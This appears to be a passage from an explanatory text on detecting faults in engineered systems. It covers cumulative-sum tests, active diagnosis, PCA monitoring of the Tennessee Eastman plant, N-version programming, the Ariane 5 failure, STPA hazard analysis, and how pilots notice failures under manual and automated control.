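Measurements contain random errors, called noise, which can greatly affect a residual. Gustafsson simulated an electric motor with two possible faults, an error in its supply voltage and an offset in its speed sensor. Without noise, residuals based on two successive readings identified each fault perfectly. With a little noise, diagnosis from the same residuals became more or less random. Using a longer series of readings separated the faults better, but the monitor then needed more time after a fault to collect enough readings.

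One way to combine many readings is the *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM. Gustafsson applies it to the squared residual, scaled by its normal average and spread. A simpler version for the room, which looks only for unexpected cold, updates a running total once a day:

g(today) = max(g(yesterday) − r − ν, 0)

The alarm sounds when g exceeds a threshold. The constant ν, called the drift term, is subtracted each day so that random errors do not build up. In a healthy room, g keeps falling back to zero. If a fault pushes the average of r below −ν, g climbs, even if no single reading looks unusual.

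Suppose the outdoor thermometer's error is normally distributed from day to day, with a standard deviation of 1 °C. An alarm that sounds when a single day's residual falls below −4 °C would give about one false alarm in 86 years. A cumulative sum with ν = 0.5 °C and a threshold of 9 °C would give even fewer. If the heater suddenly loses 5% of its output when it is 0 °C outdoors, the average residual is about −1.05 °C. The single-day alarm then takes about 20 months on average to sound, while the cumulative sum takes about 17 days.

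The test also detects slow wear earlier. If the heater loses 0.1% of its original output a day, the cumulative sum typically gives an alarm after about 50 days, when the loss is around 5%. The single-reading alarm typically takes about 100 days.

These figures assume that the errors average out. If the outdoor thermometer always reads 1 °C high, the sum grows by 0.5 °C a day and sets off a false alarm in less than three weeks. A designer can raise ν above the largest constant error expected from the sensors and the model, but the sum will then not build up in response to a fault whose effect is smaller than ν.

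### Faults that show only briefly

The designer might try to remove the effect of the weather without an outdoor thermometer, by checking only how much the residual changes from one hour to the next. If the outdoor temperature never changes by more than 1 °C an hour, the monitor can sound an alarm whenever the residual changes by more than that.

Suppose the command is fixed at 50% and the heater suddenly loses a fifth of its output. The room cools from 20 °C to 18, 17 and 16.5 °C in successive hours and approaches 16 °C. The residual changes by −2 °C in the first hour, −1 °C in the second and −0.5 °C in the third. Only the first change exceeds the threshold. The monitor then detects nothing unusual, although the heater is still faulty, so the monitor has to store the alarm for anyone who checks later. If the heater had lost the same fifth of its output over a month, no hourly change would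 have come near the threshold.

Varga calls a fault *strongly detectable* if some stable filter produces a lasting residual in response to a lasting fault. The weaker form of detectability requires only that the residual respond at some point. In the room example, the outdoor thermometer makes the fault strongly detectable, because the difference between the measured and predicted temperatures lasts as long as the fault does. In other systems, no filter can achieve this with the existing sensors, and a lasting fault affects the residual only briefly.

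### Testing a system that is too quiet

If a heater burns out completely in July, the residual stays at zero. The command is 0%, so the model of a healthy heater predicts no heat, and the broken heater supplies none. Stoustrup and Niemann warn that a monitor that only records normal operation can easily miss a fault in a part of the system that is never active.

Good regulation also makes a heating fault harder to detect in winter. When the set point is constant and the weather is steady, the temperature and the command to the heater hardly change, so further readings do little to distinguish a weak heater from a cold day. Noom, Soloviev and colleagues (2024) note in *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* that the commands and measurements of a feedback-controlled system can therefore look normal while the system is faulty.

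*Active diagnosis* means deliberately disturbing the system to get more evidence. The occupant could raise the set point from 20 °C to 21 °C and wait. The command rises by 2.5 points if the heater is healthy and the day is cold, but by 3.125 points if the heater has lost a fifth of its output. The occupant can then tell a weak heater from a cold day without an outdoor thermometer, though the room will be 1 °C too warm for a few hours.

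The weather has to stay almost constant during the test, because a 0.25 °C drop in outdoor temperature also raises a healthy heater's command by 3.125 points. Raising the set point by 4 °C would make the test four times as tolerant of such changes, but also more unpleasant. Another solution is to move the set point up and down in a regular rhythm and look only for that rhythm in the response, so that most changes in the weather average out.

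*Active Fault Diagnosis in Closed-Loop Systems* (Niemann and Poulsen, 2005) uses a periodic test signal. If the model is exact and there is no fault, the model predicts the signal's whole effect, so the signal does not appear in the residual. If the plant changes, part of the signal does appear there. The designer chooses the frequency at which a fault would affect the residual most for a given disturbance to normal operation, then limits the signal's strength.

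In one simulation, the plant began to respond 10% too strongly after ten seconds. The test signal was kept weak enough to add only about a tenth of the variation that random disturbances already caused. It was barely visible in the control error before the fault, but its trace in the residual grew clearly afterward. The example used a simple linear plant and an exact model of its healthy state, so it shows that a weak test signal can be enough, but not how well it would work on equipment whose model is uncertain.

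Stoustrup and Niemann propose two ways to detect faults by briefly changing the controller instead of adding a signal. One switches gradually between observers, each especially sensitive to a particular fault, while keeping the system stable. The other adds a term to the controller that makes the system unstable only if it has a fault. The resulting motion soon grows large enough to stand out from the noise, and the controller removes the term as soon as it detects the fault.

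Deliberate instability is unacceptable in many systems, and the authors caution against using it uncritically. They suggest it for equipment on a test bench, or for faults such as a blocked air passage in a supermarket refrigerator, where the air temperature could drift for a few minutes without harm. The crew with the leaking fuel tank took a comparable risk when they disconnected the autopilot and let the aircraft roll.

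The computer can also use the latest measurements to choose each test command. Noom and colleagues divide such methods into two groups. Methods based on strict limits on the disturbances can guarantee the right diagnosis, but often need stronger test signals. Probabilistic methods usually disturb the system less, but are designed only to make a wrong diagnosis unlikely. Both require heavy computation. Noom and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a computer needed 7.5 hours to work out a testing strategy for only three possible commands and three simple models. Their own method minimizes an upper limit on the probability of error, which is easier to calculate than the probability itself, and they tested it in simulations with and without feedback.

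One method starts from a list of candidate models, one for the healthy system and one for each anticipated fault, and updates the probability of each as measurements arrive. Because these probabilities always add up to one, the method can assign a high probability to the model that fits least badly when the actual fault is missing from the list.

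## Detecting failures that nobody listed

Suppose a hot-water pipe leaks behind a heated room's wall and adds 200 watts of heat. It is 0 °C outdoors, and a controller with integral action lowers the command from 50% to 40% to hold the room at 20 °C. Without the leak, the room would settle at 16 °C at that command, so the temperature residual is +4 °C, while the power residual is zero. A thermometer that reads 4 °C too high produces the same two residuals. If the monitor's list of faults includes bad thermometers but not leaking pipes, it reports a bad thermometer, and the owner replaces the thermometer while the pipe keeps leaking.

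A *fault library* lists anticipated faults and the signature of each. It lets a monitor identify a listed fault and recommend a repair. When an unlisted fault occurs, the monitor either finds no match or misidentifies it as a similar listed fault.

The alternative is to describe only normal behaviour and raise an alarm at any departure from it. A monitor can learn from records of winters without faults that the command is close to 50% when it is 0 °C outdoors. A command of 40% at that temperature then sets off the alarm whatever the cause, but the alarm does not show whether the fault is in the plumbing or the thermometer.

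### Learning what normal readings look like

The simplest description of normal behaviour is an upper and a lower limit for each sensor. These limits miss faults that change only the relation between readings. For example, a heater that has lost a fifth of its output needs a command of 62.5% at 0 °C, but neither value is outside its limits because healthy heaters often run at 62.5% and 0 °C is a common temperature. Separate limits also cause false alarms in large plants. With 52 independent, normally distributed readings and limits at three standard deviations, a healthy plant has at least one reading outside its limits about 13% of the time.

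*Principal component analysis* (PCA) describes how readings normally vary together. Suppose that over a healthy winter the outdoor temperature averages 0 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the command averages 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The monitor first converts both readings to standard deviations from their averages:

z₁ = T_out / 4 and z₂ = (u − 50) / 10

On a day at −4 °C, the command is 60%, so z₁ is −1 and z₂ is 1. On a graph of z₂ against z₁, healthy days lie near the line z₂ = −z₁. Sunshine and draughts scatter them a little, and we assume a correlation of −0.98.

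Next, the method finds the direction in which the healthy readings vary most, which here runs along the line, and the direction at right angles to it. A day's position in these two directions is

t₁ = (z₂ − z₁) / √2 and t₂ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

With a correlation of −0.98, the variance of t₁ is λ₁ = 1.98 and that of t₂ is only 0.02. The engineer keeps t₁ as the description of normal variation and treats t₂ as noise. Each gives an alarm statistic:

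T² = t₁² / λ₁ and SPE = t₂²

T² measures how far a day lies from the average along the line. SPE, the *squared prediction error*, is the squared distance from the line. Alarm limits at three standard deviations are 9 for T² and 0.18 for SPE. With more sensors, the engineer keeps several components. T² is then the sum of their scaled squares, and SPE is the sum of the squares of the remaining components.

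| Day | Outdoor temperature | Command | T² (limit 9) | SPE (limit 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, cold | −4 °C | 60% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Healthy, exceptional frost | −16 °C | 90% | 16.2 | 0 |
| Heater has lost a fifth of its output | 0 °C | 62.5% | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| Leaking hot-water pipe | 0 °C | 40% | 0.3 | 0.50 |

The weak heater and the leak break the usual relation between weather and command, so they exceed the SPE limit. The frost exceeds the T² limit although nothing is wrong, because the alarm responds to anything unlike the past winter. Small faults still go undetected. At 0 °C, the heater has to lose about 11% of its output before SPE reaches its limit.

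PCA treats each set of readings as unrelated to the one before, although a real plant's readings depend on its recent past. Russell, Chiang and Braatz (2000), in *Fault detection in industrial processes using canonical variate analysis*, examined two methods that account for this dependence, dynamic PCA and canonical variate analysis. Much of the later work in this line uses the same test, a simulated chemical plant.

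### The Tennessee Eastman plant

The *Tennessee Eastman process* is a simulation that the Eastman Chemical Company based on a real plant, and Downs and Vogel published it in 1993. The simulated plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and feedback loops control it. The simulation provides 41 measurements and 11 control settings, and researchers can switch on any of about 20 faults at a known time.

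Three of these faults are known to be hard to detect. Fault 3 is a sudden change in the temperature of one feed, fault 9 is a random variation in the same temperature, and fault 15 is a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water line. The plant has no thermometer on that feed, so a monitor has to infer faults 3 and 9 from small effects elsewhere.

*Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained only on healthy runs, so it had seen no faults in training. The paper measures how often the network gave a faulty stretch of readings a higher anomaly score than a healthy one, which would be 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. The result was 0.500 on fault 3, 0.537 on fault 9 and 0.519 on fault 15. The average was 0.77 over all 20 faults and 0.82 without these three,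 which researchers often leave out of comparisons. Leaving them out makes a detector look better at noticing unlisted faults than it would be in a real plant, where difficult faults can't be excluded.

These faults are hard to detect, but cumulative sums have revealed all three. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports that a learned detector did better than its competitors on several difficult faults, including 9 and 15. Detection also depends on the size of the fault. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) describes a test with ten simulated plants, one of which had a weakened version of fault 3, 4 or 9. PCA detected none of these faults, while a method that fits a curved surface to the healthy readings did better on faults 3 and 4 at the largest size tested.

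Fault 5 shows how feedback masks a fault. The temperature of the condenser's cooling water changes suddenly and stays changed. The control loops compensate, most measurements return to their usual range, and some alarm statistics fall back below their limits even though the fault persists. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors built from data from normal operation. The table gives the percentage of readings that each detector classified correctly for fault 5 and for fault 4, a similar change in the reactor's cooling water.

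| Detector | Fault 4 | Fault 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate limits for each sensor | 87% | 41% |
| A version of PCA | 85% | 16% |
| Autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs the readings | 86% | 66% |
| LSTM, a network that predicts sequences of readings | 99% | 29% |
| Regressions that predict each reading from all the others | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In the benchmark's usual test run, the fault begins after 8 of 48 hours, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 17% of the time. If these tests followed that layout, the PCA detector missed nearly all of fault 5. The regressions probably succeeded because compensation returns many readings to normal but leaves some control settings at values that no longer match those readings.

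A detector can also miss a lasting fault because of how it processes its readings. The graph network by Ammar Khodja and colleagues scored only 0.515 on fault 4. Every method in the table caught that fault at least 85% of the time, though by a different measure. Before scoring, the researchers subtracted each reading's average over a window of up to two and a half hours, which removes most of a sudden change once it has settled. The network scored about 0.9 on most faults that keep varying.

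A test can still depend on the listed faults even when the model is trained only on healthy data. For the graph network, the researchers kept 35 of the 52 quantities, chosen by how much each changed under the benchmark's faults. A failure outside the benchmark might have shown up in one of the 17 they dropped.

The definition of "healthy" can also be too broad. A plant that makes several products has several normal states, and *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) calls the weakness this creates in a single model a "blind spot". Suppose the occupants of the heated room choose 17 °C at night and 20 °C by day, and the monitor receives only the outdoor temperature and the command. When it is 0 °C outside, the monitor has to accept both 42.5% and 50% as normal. If the thermometer reads 3 °C high during the day, the command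 is 42.5%, the same as on an ordinary night, so the monitor misses the fault.

### From an alarm to a cause

A fault library does far better at diagnosis when it includes the fault. In the comparison of detectors, Ammar Khodja and colleagues also trained classifiers on labelled examples of the 20 faults, and the best identified the right fault 99% of the time. That figure covers only the listed faults, since an ordinary classifier must assign every reading to one of the 20. *Open-set* methods, such as the one in *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025), can also answer "none of these", which again requires deciding how unfamiliar a reading must be to get that answer.

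An engineer can use a model of normal behaviour to narrow down the cause of a failure by checking which readings depart most from it. For fault 4, the largest departure was in the flow of cooling water to the reactor. This was the right part of the plant, but the cause was a change in the water's temperature, and the controller had changed the flow in response. *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics fault detection and identification* (Chiang and Braatz, 2003) adds an engineer's map of which quantities affect which others, so that the search can work back from such a response to its cause.

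Learning the physical links between sensors and controls from healthy data alone is harder than detecting a fault. Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared the connections their network had learned with 22 known links. None of the network's ten strongest connections matched a known link, while four of the ten strongest simple correlations did.

### Why no detector covers everything

The difficulty with unlisted failures does not depend on any one method. The argument for a general limit has three premises:

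1. A detector has to compare its readings with some expectation of what they should be.
2. That expectation can concern only quantities that the detector measures or calculates from its measurements.
3. For any realistic set of sensors, some failure leaves all these quantities, and the relations between them, as they would be in a healthy system.

The detector therefore responds to such a failure just as it responds to a healthy system. An alarm may still occur during the failure, but only as often as false alarms occur when the system is healthy. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate and the false alarm rate equally.

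The first premise also applies to learned detectors, which get their expectation from training data instead of from a person who writes it down. If the heater had already lost a fifth of its output during the winter that the monitor recorded as healthy, a command of 62.5% at 0 °C would count as normal, and repairing the heater would set off the alarm.

Tests and combinations of readings can reveal failures that passive monitoring of single readings misses, but only if evidence of the failure reaches a sensor. For example, raising the set point can reveal a weak heater. A monitor that measures only temperature, weather and electricity receives no evidence of carbon monoxide from a neighbour's boiler, so it cannot detect the gas however it processes the readings.

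The third premise is a claim about real systems and has exceptions. For example, a program can completely check the result of sorting a list by confirming that the items are in order and that none has been lost or added. But in a room, an aircraft or a chemical plant, more things matter than the sensors measure. The argument implies that every set of sensors in such a system has some gap, not that any particular failure must stay hidden. A carbon monoxide alarm, for instance, fills one gap and leaves others.

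### Checking the outcome

One approach is to measure the final outcome independently instead of trying to foresee causes. A thermometer in the cold study would reveal a problem whether the cause was a misplaced thermostat, a weak heater or a fault that nobody has thought of, as long as the study gets cold. Designers then need to list only the results that matter, which are far fewer than the things that could spoil them.

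Outcome checks catch many unlisted failures, provided that someone has decided what counts as harm and chosen sensors that can detect it. A room thermometer, for example, gives no warning of carbon monoxide. The harm must also build up slowly enough for the check to help. A frost alarm with its own thermometer can save the pipes in a house that cools over a day, but a measurement of whether an airbag opened comes after the crash.

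### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Another approach is to build the same function several times to different designs and compare the results. If the designs fail independently, a disagreement reveals a failure even if nobody listed it. In software this is called *N-version programming*. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system accepts the answer that the majority of the programs give.

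In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

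The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Voting would still have reduced failures. By calculation from the experiment's tables, an average program failed on about 700 of the million cases. In an average group of three, at least two programs failed together on about 37 cases, 19 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the number would have been about one. Some of the 37 might have been detectable, because a program counted as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, and two failing programs could give different wrong answers.

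The shared mistakes came mostly from the problem and how people think about it. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked a way in which three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the 45 faults appeared in two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis all the common faults appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may remove individual slips more readily than shared misunderstandings, which would leave the surviving faults especially likely to coincide.

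The study covered one application, with short programs written by students, and the researchers did not conclude that diverse programs are useless. Their result is a reason to put less trust in agreement between programs. Some engineers had proposed running two versions on large numbers of tests and accepting the answer whenever they agreed, which would have missed any errors the two versions shared.

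Ordinary testing also cannot show that versions fail independently at the very low failure rates the most critical systems require, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. One failure in a billion hours, for example, is one in about 114,000 years of operation. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with the method now that language models write programs cheaply. The lower cost makes more versions affordable but does not make their errors independent.

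### A rocket in which no part broke

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after ignition and broke up. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's attitude and motion. One was active and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software.

The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One of its functions aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, which had been useful on Ariane 4 but served no purpose on Ariane 5. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so a number in this function grew past 32,767, the largest whole number that fits in the 16-bit format to which the program converted it.

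The program detected the error. Its specification required a unit to report any such error and shut down, and both units did so within a fraction of a second, the backup first. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air tore the boosters away.

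The detector worked, but the shutdown response was designed for a different kind of fault. Shutting down a unit is sensible if a random hardware fault has damaged it and the other unit is healthy. Here the hardware in both units was healthy, but they had the same design error. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board criticized a culture that addressed only random hardware failures. It suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates of attitude.

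The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so a second team working from that document would also have lacked it. That team would have had the same instruction to make the units shut down after an error. Diverse software might still have helped if the second team had protected the conversion.

Ariane 5 also had an outcome check, a self-destruct system that correctly destroyed the rocket when the links to the boosters broke. This limited the danger to people on the ground but came too late to save the flight. A check before launch would have been more useful. The investigators concluded that feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight signals to the real inertial reference units would have exposed the error, but the full flight simulations used software substitutes for the units.

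### Looking for unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, who had run the programming experiment with Knight, later developed a hazard analysis for accidents like this one. Her *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) treats safety as a control problem, so it can find a danger even where every part meets its specification. It is a method for designers, who use it before the system runs, and has four steps:

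1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask when it would be hazardous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each of these could happen, including through a controller's false picture of the plant.

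For Ariane 5, analysts could examine the command "shut down the inertial unit", which is hazardous in flight if the other unit has also stopped. In the last step, they look for what could stop both units, and identical software is an obvious candidate. They can identify this risk without knowing which number would overflow, which is an advantage over working from a list of broken parts.

Working backwards from a known accident makes STPA look better than it may have been at the time. The Ariane engineers examined the conversions that could overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected because they believed the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. A team using STPA with the same belief might have dismissed the same scenario. Evidence that STPA finds such errors has to come from analyses made before anyone knows the outcome.

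STPA also depends on what analysts put into the first two steps. If nobody lists carbon monoxide poisoning as a loss, an analysis of a heating system can cover cold rooms thoroughly and still omit the poisoning. A drawing of the hospital's computer systems made before its 67-hour outage would have omitted the forgotten software modules.

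## Watching or controlling: when people notice a failure

A person can sometimes notice a failure that no detector covers, but automation changes the evidence available to that person. A pilot who flies by hand is part of the feedback loop, while a pilot who supervises an autopilot is *out of the loop*, watching the system without controlling it. Experiments since the 1960s have compared how well people notice failures in these two roles, with conflicting results.

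There are good reasons to expect either the people controlling a system or the people watching it to be better at noticing a failure. People who control a system know which commands they gave and can feel their hands working harder. But controlling it takes attention, and they may correct for a fault so well that its effect disappears from the display. People who only watch have more attention free to look for faults, but the display is often their only source of information.

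### Faster at the controls

Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, tested five students who were learning to fly. Each student used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. In the watching condition an autopilot did the steering, with a time delay adjusted so that its errors were about as large as the student's. The simulated failure changed how the cursor responded to the joystick:

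Y = (1 − a) / s + a / s²

Here 1/s represents a joystick that sets the cursor's speed, 1/s² represents a joystick that sets its acceleration, and a is the weight given to the acceleration term. The failure raised a from 0.3 to 0.9, which made the cursor slower to start and harder to stop. Students pressed a trigger when they noticed the change, and a press within six seconds counted as a hit.

The students reacted considerably faster when steering than when watching, but they also missed more failures. On average they detected about 48% of failures when steering and 69% when watching, with false-alarm rates of about 12% and 14%. All five detected a higher share when watching. Wickens and Kessel describe the controllers as "only slightly less accurate", using a measure that combines detections with false alarms. They saw their result as support for Laurence Young's experiment, published in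 1969, in which watchers took two to five times as long as controllers to detect a change.

Because each student did both tasks, habits from one could carry over to the other. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens therefore repeated the comparison with separate groups, 18 students in all. This time the controllers were both faster and more accurate than the watchers. Their advantage on a score combining speed and accuracy was about five times as large as in the first experiment. The watchers did about as well as before, so the larger advantage came from the controllers doing better. Kessel and Wickens suggest that students who alternated between the tasks had learned to rely on the screen and neglect what they felt through the joystick.

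After three days, two of the groups switched tasks. Students who had controlled first were better at watching than students new to the experiment. A third group that watched throughout showed no gain, so familiarity with the equipment probably does not explain the result. Students who had watched first had a small advantage on their first day at the controls, but it was not statistically reliable and was gone by the second. Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, likewise report that the skill transferred from controlling to watching but not the other way. Practice at the controls may make people better supervisors of automation, but these experiments tested this over only a few days.

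### What the hand feels

In the first experiment, the students' hands began to move faster after a failure, before they pressed the trigger. Controllers' detections accumulated quickly for about the first second and then more slowly, while watchers' detections accumulated at a steadier rate. Wickens and Kessel concluded that the controllers had felt their own hands adapting to the change.

A person who adapts in this way masks the fault much as a thermostat does, but can briefly feel the control effort growing. Wickens and Kessel thought this cue lasted only a few seconds, perhaps because the students soon forgot how normal steering had felt. After that, controllers had to rely on the screen, which their own corrections had made less informative.

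A later test did not support this explanation. According to *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, Kessel and Wickens compared a joystick that had 520 grams of resistance with one that had none. They expected people to detect fewer failures with the free joystick, but detection was no worse. This counts against resistance as the source of the cue, but felt feedback could still play a role, because people can sense the position and speed of their hands even when nothing pushes back.

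The samples were also too small to show how a second task affects the comparison. In a conference version of the first study, with three subjects, Wickens and Kessel (1977) concluded that the controllers' advantage grew when people had more to do. They found no such change with five students. In the experiment with separate groups, the second task hurt the controllers somewhat more than the watchers. But the controllers noticed failures faster than the watchers in both of the larger experiments.

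### Pilots who missed failures while flying by hand

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, reached the opposite conclusion with 15 professional pilots. The pilots made simulated landings in low visibility, with an autopilot controlling the lateral path, the vertical path, both or neither. In some landings a failure affected one of the two paths. Gawron reports that pilots took longer to detect a failure when they were flying the affected path by hand, and that every failure they missed was on a path they were flying by hand.

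Flying by hand also left the pilots less spare attention, with workload lowest when they only monitored and highest when they actively controlled the aircraft. (Gawron's review reports this result backwards.) But detection times did not rise steadily with workload, so Ephrath and Curry concluded that taking part in the control affected detection separately from workload.

The studies may disagree largely because they used different kinds of failure. Wickens and Kessel describe an earlier report of Ephrath's work in which the failure gradually pushed the aircraft off its path. A pilot could correct this without learning a new way of steering, so there was little unusual to feel. In the joystick experiments, the old way of steering suddenly stopped working well.

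In both sets of experiments, the autopilot did not adapt its method of control to the failure, so people watching could see much of the effect on their displays. A real autopilot may mask far more of the effect, as one did before the China Airlines 747 rolled over. These comparisons may therefore overstate how well people would notice failures when watching automation that compensates well.

### Useful cues and enough attention to use them

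In 1981 the engineer William Rouse proposed a way to reconcile these results. In the passage that Gawron quotes, he conjectures that controlling helps people detect failures if it gives them cues to the failure and the workload is low enough for them to use those cues. Otherwise, controlling only takes attention away from detection. The joystick task met both conditions, while the landing task was demanding and gave few extra cues.

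Rouse already knew about the conflict he was explaining, so later experiments provide a better test. In *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection*, Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987) gave nine people a decision-making task on a computer. The same errors appeared whether a person or the computer did the task. People were better at distinguishing errors from normal events when the computer did it. Doing it themselves raised their workload and made them more reluctant to report an error. This fits Rouse's rule if making the decisions by hand supplied no extra cue. In *Effect of level of automation and failure frequency on operator performance*, a master's thesis on simulated moon landings, Taula (2013) also found better detection with more automation, but the sample was very small.

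In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) put 20 licensed pilots in a moving simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot experienced a gradual engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on. A pressure gauge clearly showed the engine failure, but the displays gave no obvious sign of the ice. The autopilot moved the pilot's control column, so pilots could see and feel its corrections.

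| Problem | Control | Average time to detection | Most common first cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 seconds | Engine pressure gauge (13 of 20 pilots) |
| Engine failure | By hand | 20.8 seconds | Motion of the aircraft (13 of 20) |
| Ice | Autopilot | 77.7 seconds | Movement of the control column (12 of 20) |
| Ice | By hand | 69.8 seconds | Need to keep correcting a nose-up tendency (all 20) |

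The results broadly agree with Rouse. The gauge gave the watching pilots information about the engine failure that they could not get by feel, and they detected it in nearly the same time as pilots flying by hand. Flying by hand supplied a cue to the ice, and those pilots noticed it about eight seconds sooner than the watching pilots, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

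More strikingly, eight pilots using the autopilot noticed the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two who were flying by hand. Van den Eijkel and colleagues suspect that those two had been correcting for the ice without realizing it. Among the pilots using the autopilot, those who kept their hands on the control column noticed the ice 23 seconds earlier on average. The pilots chose whether to do this, so those who held the column may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, the result suggests that someone supervising an autopilot can still feel some of what it is doing.

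Another experiment suggests that Rouse's rule leaves out how people use the attention that automation can free. Gawron describes a 1996 summary by Parasuraman and colleagues of a study in which people did a tracking task, managed fuel by hand, and either checked the engines themselves or supervised automation that did so. They detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they checked the engines themselves and less than 40% when the checking was automated. They did much better with the extra manual task, even though it should have left them less attention. People may not give the attention that automation frees to the part that fails. One reason is complacency, which means checking automation less than its actual reliability warrants.

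Rouse's rule is also hard to refute because it does not specify how low the workload has to be. If controllers detect fewer failures, one can always say they were too busy. For a fair test, researchers need to choose a measure of workload and list the available cues before the experiment begins.

### When the only sign is a missing correction

The form of a failure can matter as much as who is in control. In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968), 18 airline pilots each flew 39 approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator. In some approaches the autopilot slowly drifted, moving the controls when it should not have. In others it had a *passive failure*, in which it stopped responding to its input signals. The pilots had 30 seconds to notice.

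Pilots missed 5 of 216 slow drifts but 39 of 216 passive failures. These totals include approaches with extra warning displays. Without those displays, pilots missed 21 of 72 passive failures (29%). A general caution light reduced the misses only to 16 of 72, while a panel that identified the failure reduced them to 2 of 72.

A passive failure is hard to notice because nothing happens at first. Like the thermometer stuck at exactly 20 °C, a frozen controller looks the same as a working one with nothing to correct. In the aircraft, pilots had to notice a missing correction while turbulence and normal autopilot activity kept the instruments moving. Without extra warnings, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to respond to the passive failures they detected, compared with 7.2 seconds for slow drifts. The aircraft descended about 146 feet in those 15.7 seconds, and the failures began between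 450 and 100 feet above the ground.

The pilots also had an advantage over those on a normal flight, because they must soon have realized that every approach would include a failure. Even then, Vreuls and colleagues found that pilots were worse at detecting faults in their displays when they had the extra work of flying just one axis by hand than when they monitored the full autopilot. This agrees with Ephrath and Curry's result.

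People also notice some drifts faster than others. Gawron reports two simulator studies, the first by Beringer and the second by Beringer and Harris. In the first, 29 pilots took 21 to 85 seconds to respond to a slow change in pitch and 12 to 54 seconds to respond to an unwanted roll command. The second study, with 24 pilots, covered a wider range of malfunctions.

| Malfunction | Shortest and longest response times |
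|---|---|
| Roll of 12° to 15° per second | 1.1 to 4.9 seconds |
| Runaway nose-down pitch | 3.6 to 15.8 seconds |
| Pitch drift of 0.2° per second | 0.3 to 73.7 seconds |
| Slow drift of the attitude indicator | 12.7 to 263 seconds |

The 0.3-second response to the pitch drift was probably a coincidence, since the pitch would have changed by less than a tenth of a degree. The other times show a clear trend, but an early response does not necessarily mean a small deviation. A fast failure is easier to notice but leaves less time to act. If nothing opposed it, a roll of 12° per second would tip the aircraft by nearly 60° in 4.9 seconds, while the slow pitch drift would take almost five minutes to change the pitch by that much.

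The most deceptive of these faults was in the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is level. One pilot took more than four minutes to respond to it. Flying by hand does not protect against a false measurement that the pilot trusts. If the indicator drifts slowly, a pilot who keeps it centred steers the aircraft away from level, just as a thermostat with a biased thermometer moves the room away from its set point.

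### An autopilot that stopped holding altitude

On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, were preparing to land at Miami when the light for the nose landing gear failed to come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that altitude and began to investigate. While they worked on the light, the autopilot stopped holding altitude but stayed engaged. Most likely, one of the pilots had leaned on the control column, because the autopilot was designed to release the altitude setting when a pilot pushed the column with moderate force.

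The aircraft began to descend too gently for anyone to feel, and the night over the Everglades was dark, with few lights below. The altimeters showed the loss of height. A chime sounded when the aircraft had dropped about 250 feet, but no one in the cockpit reacted. An air traffic controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar and asked how things were coming along, but didn't mention the height. He later testified that brief errors in the radar's altitude readings were not unusual. The aircraft hit the ground shortly afterwards, and 101 people died. The landing gear had been down all along, and the light's bulbs had burnt out.

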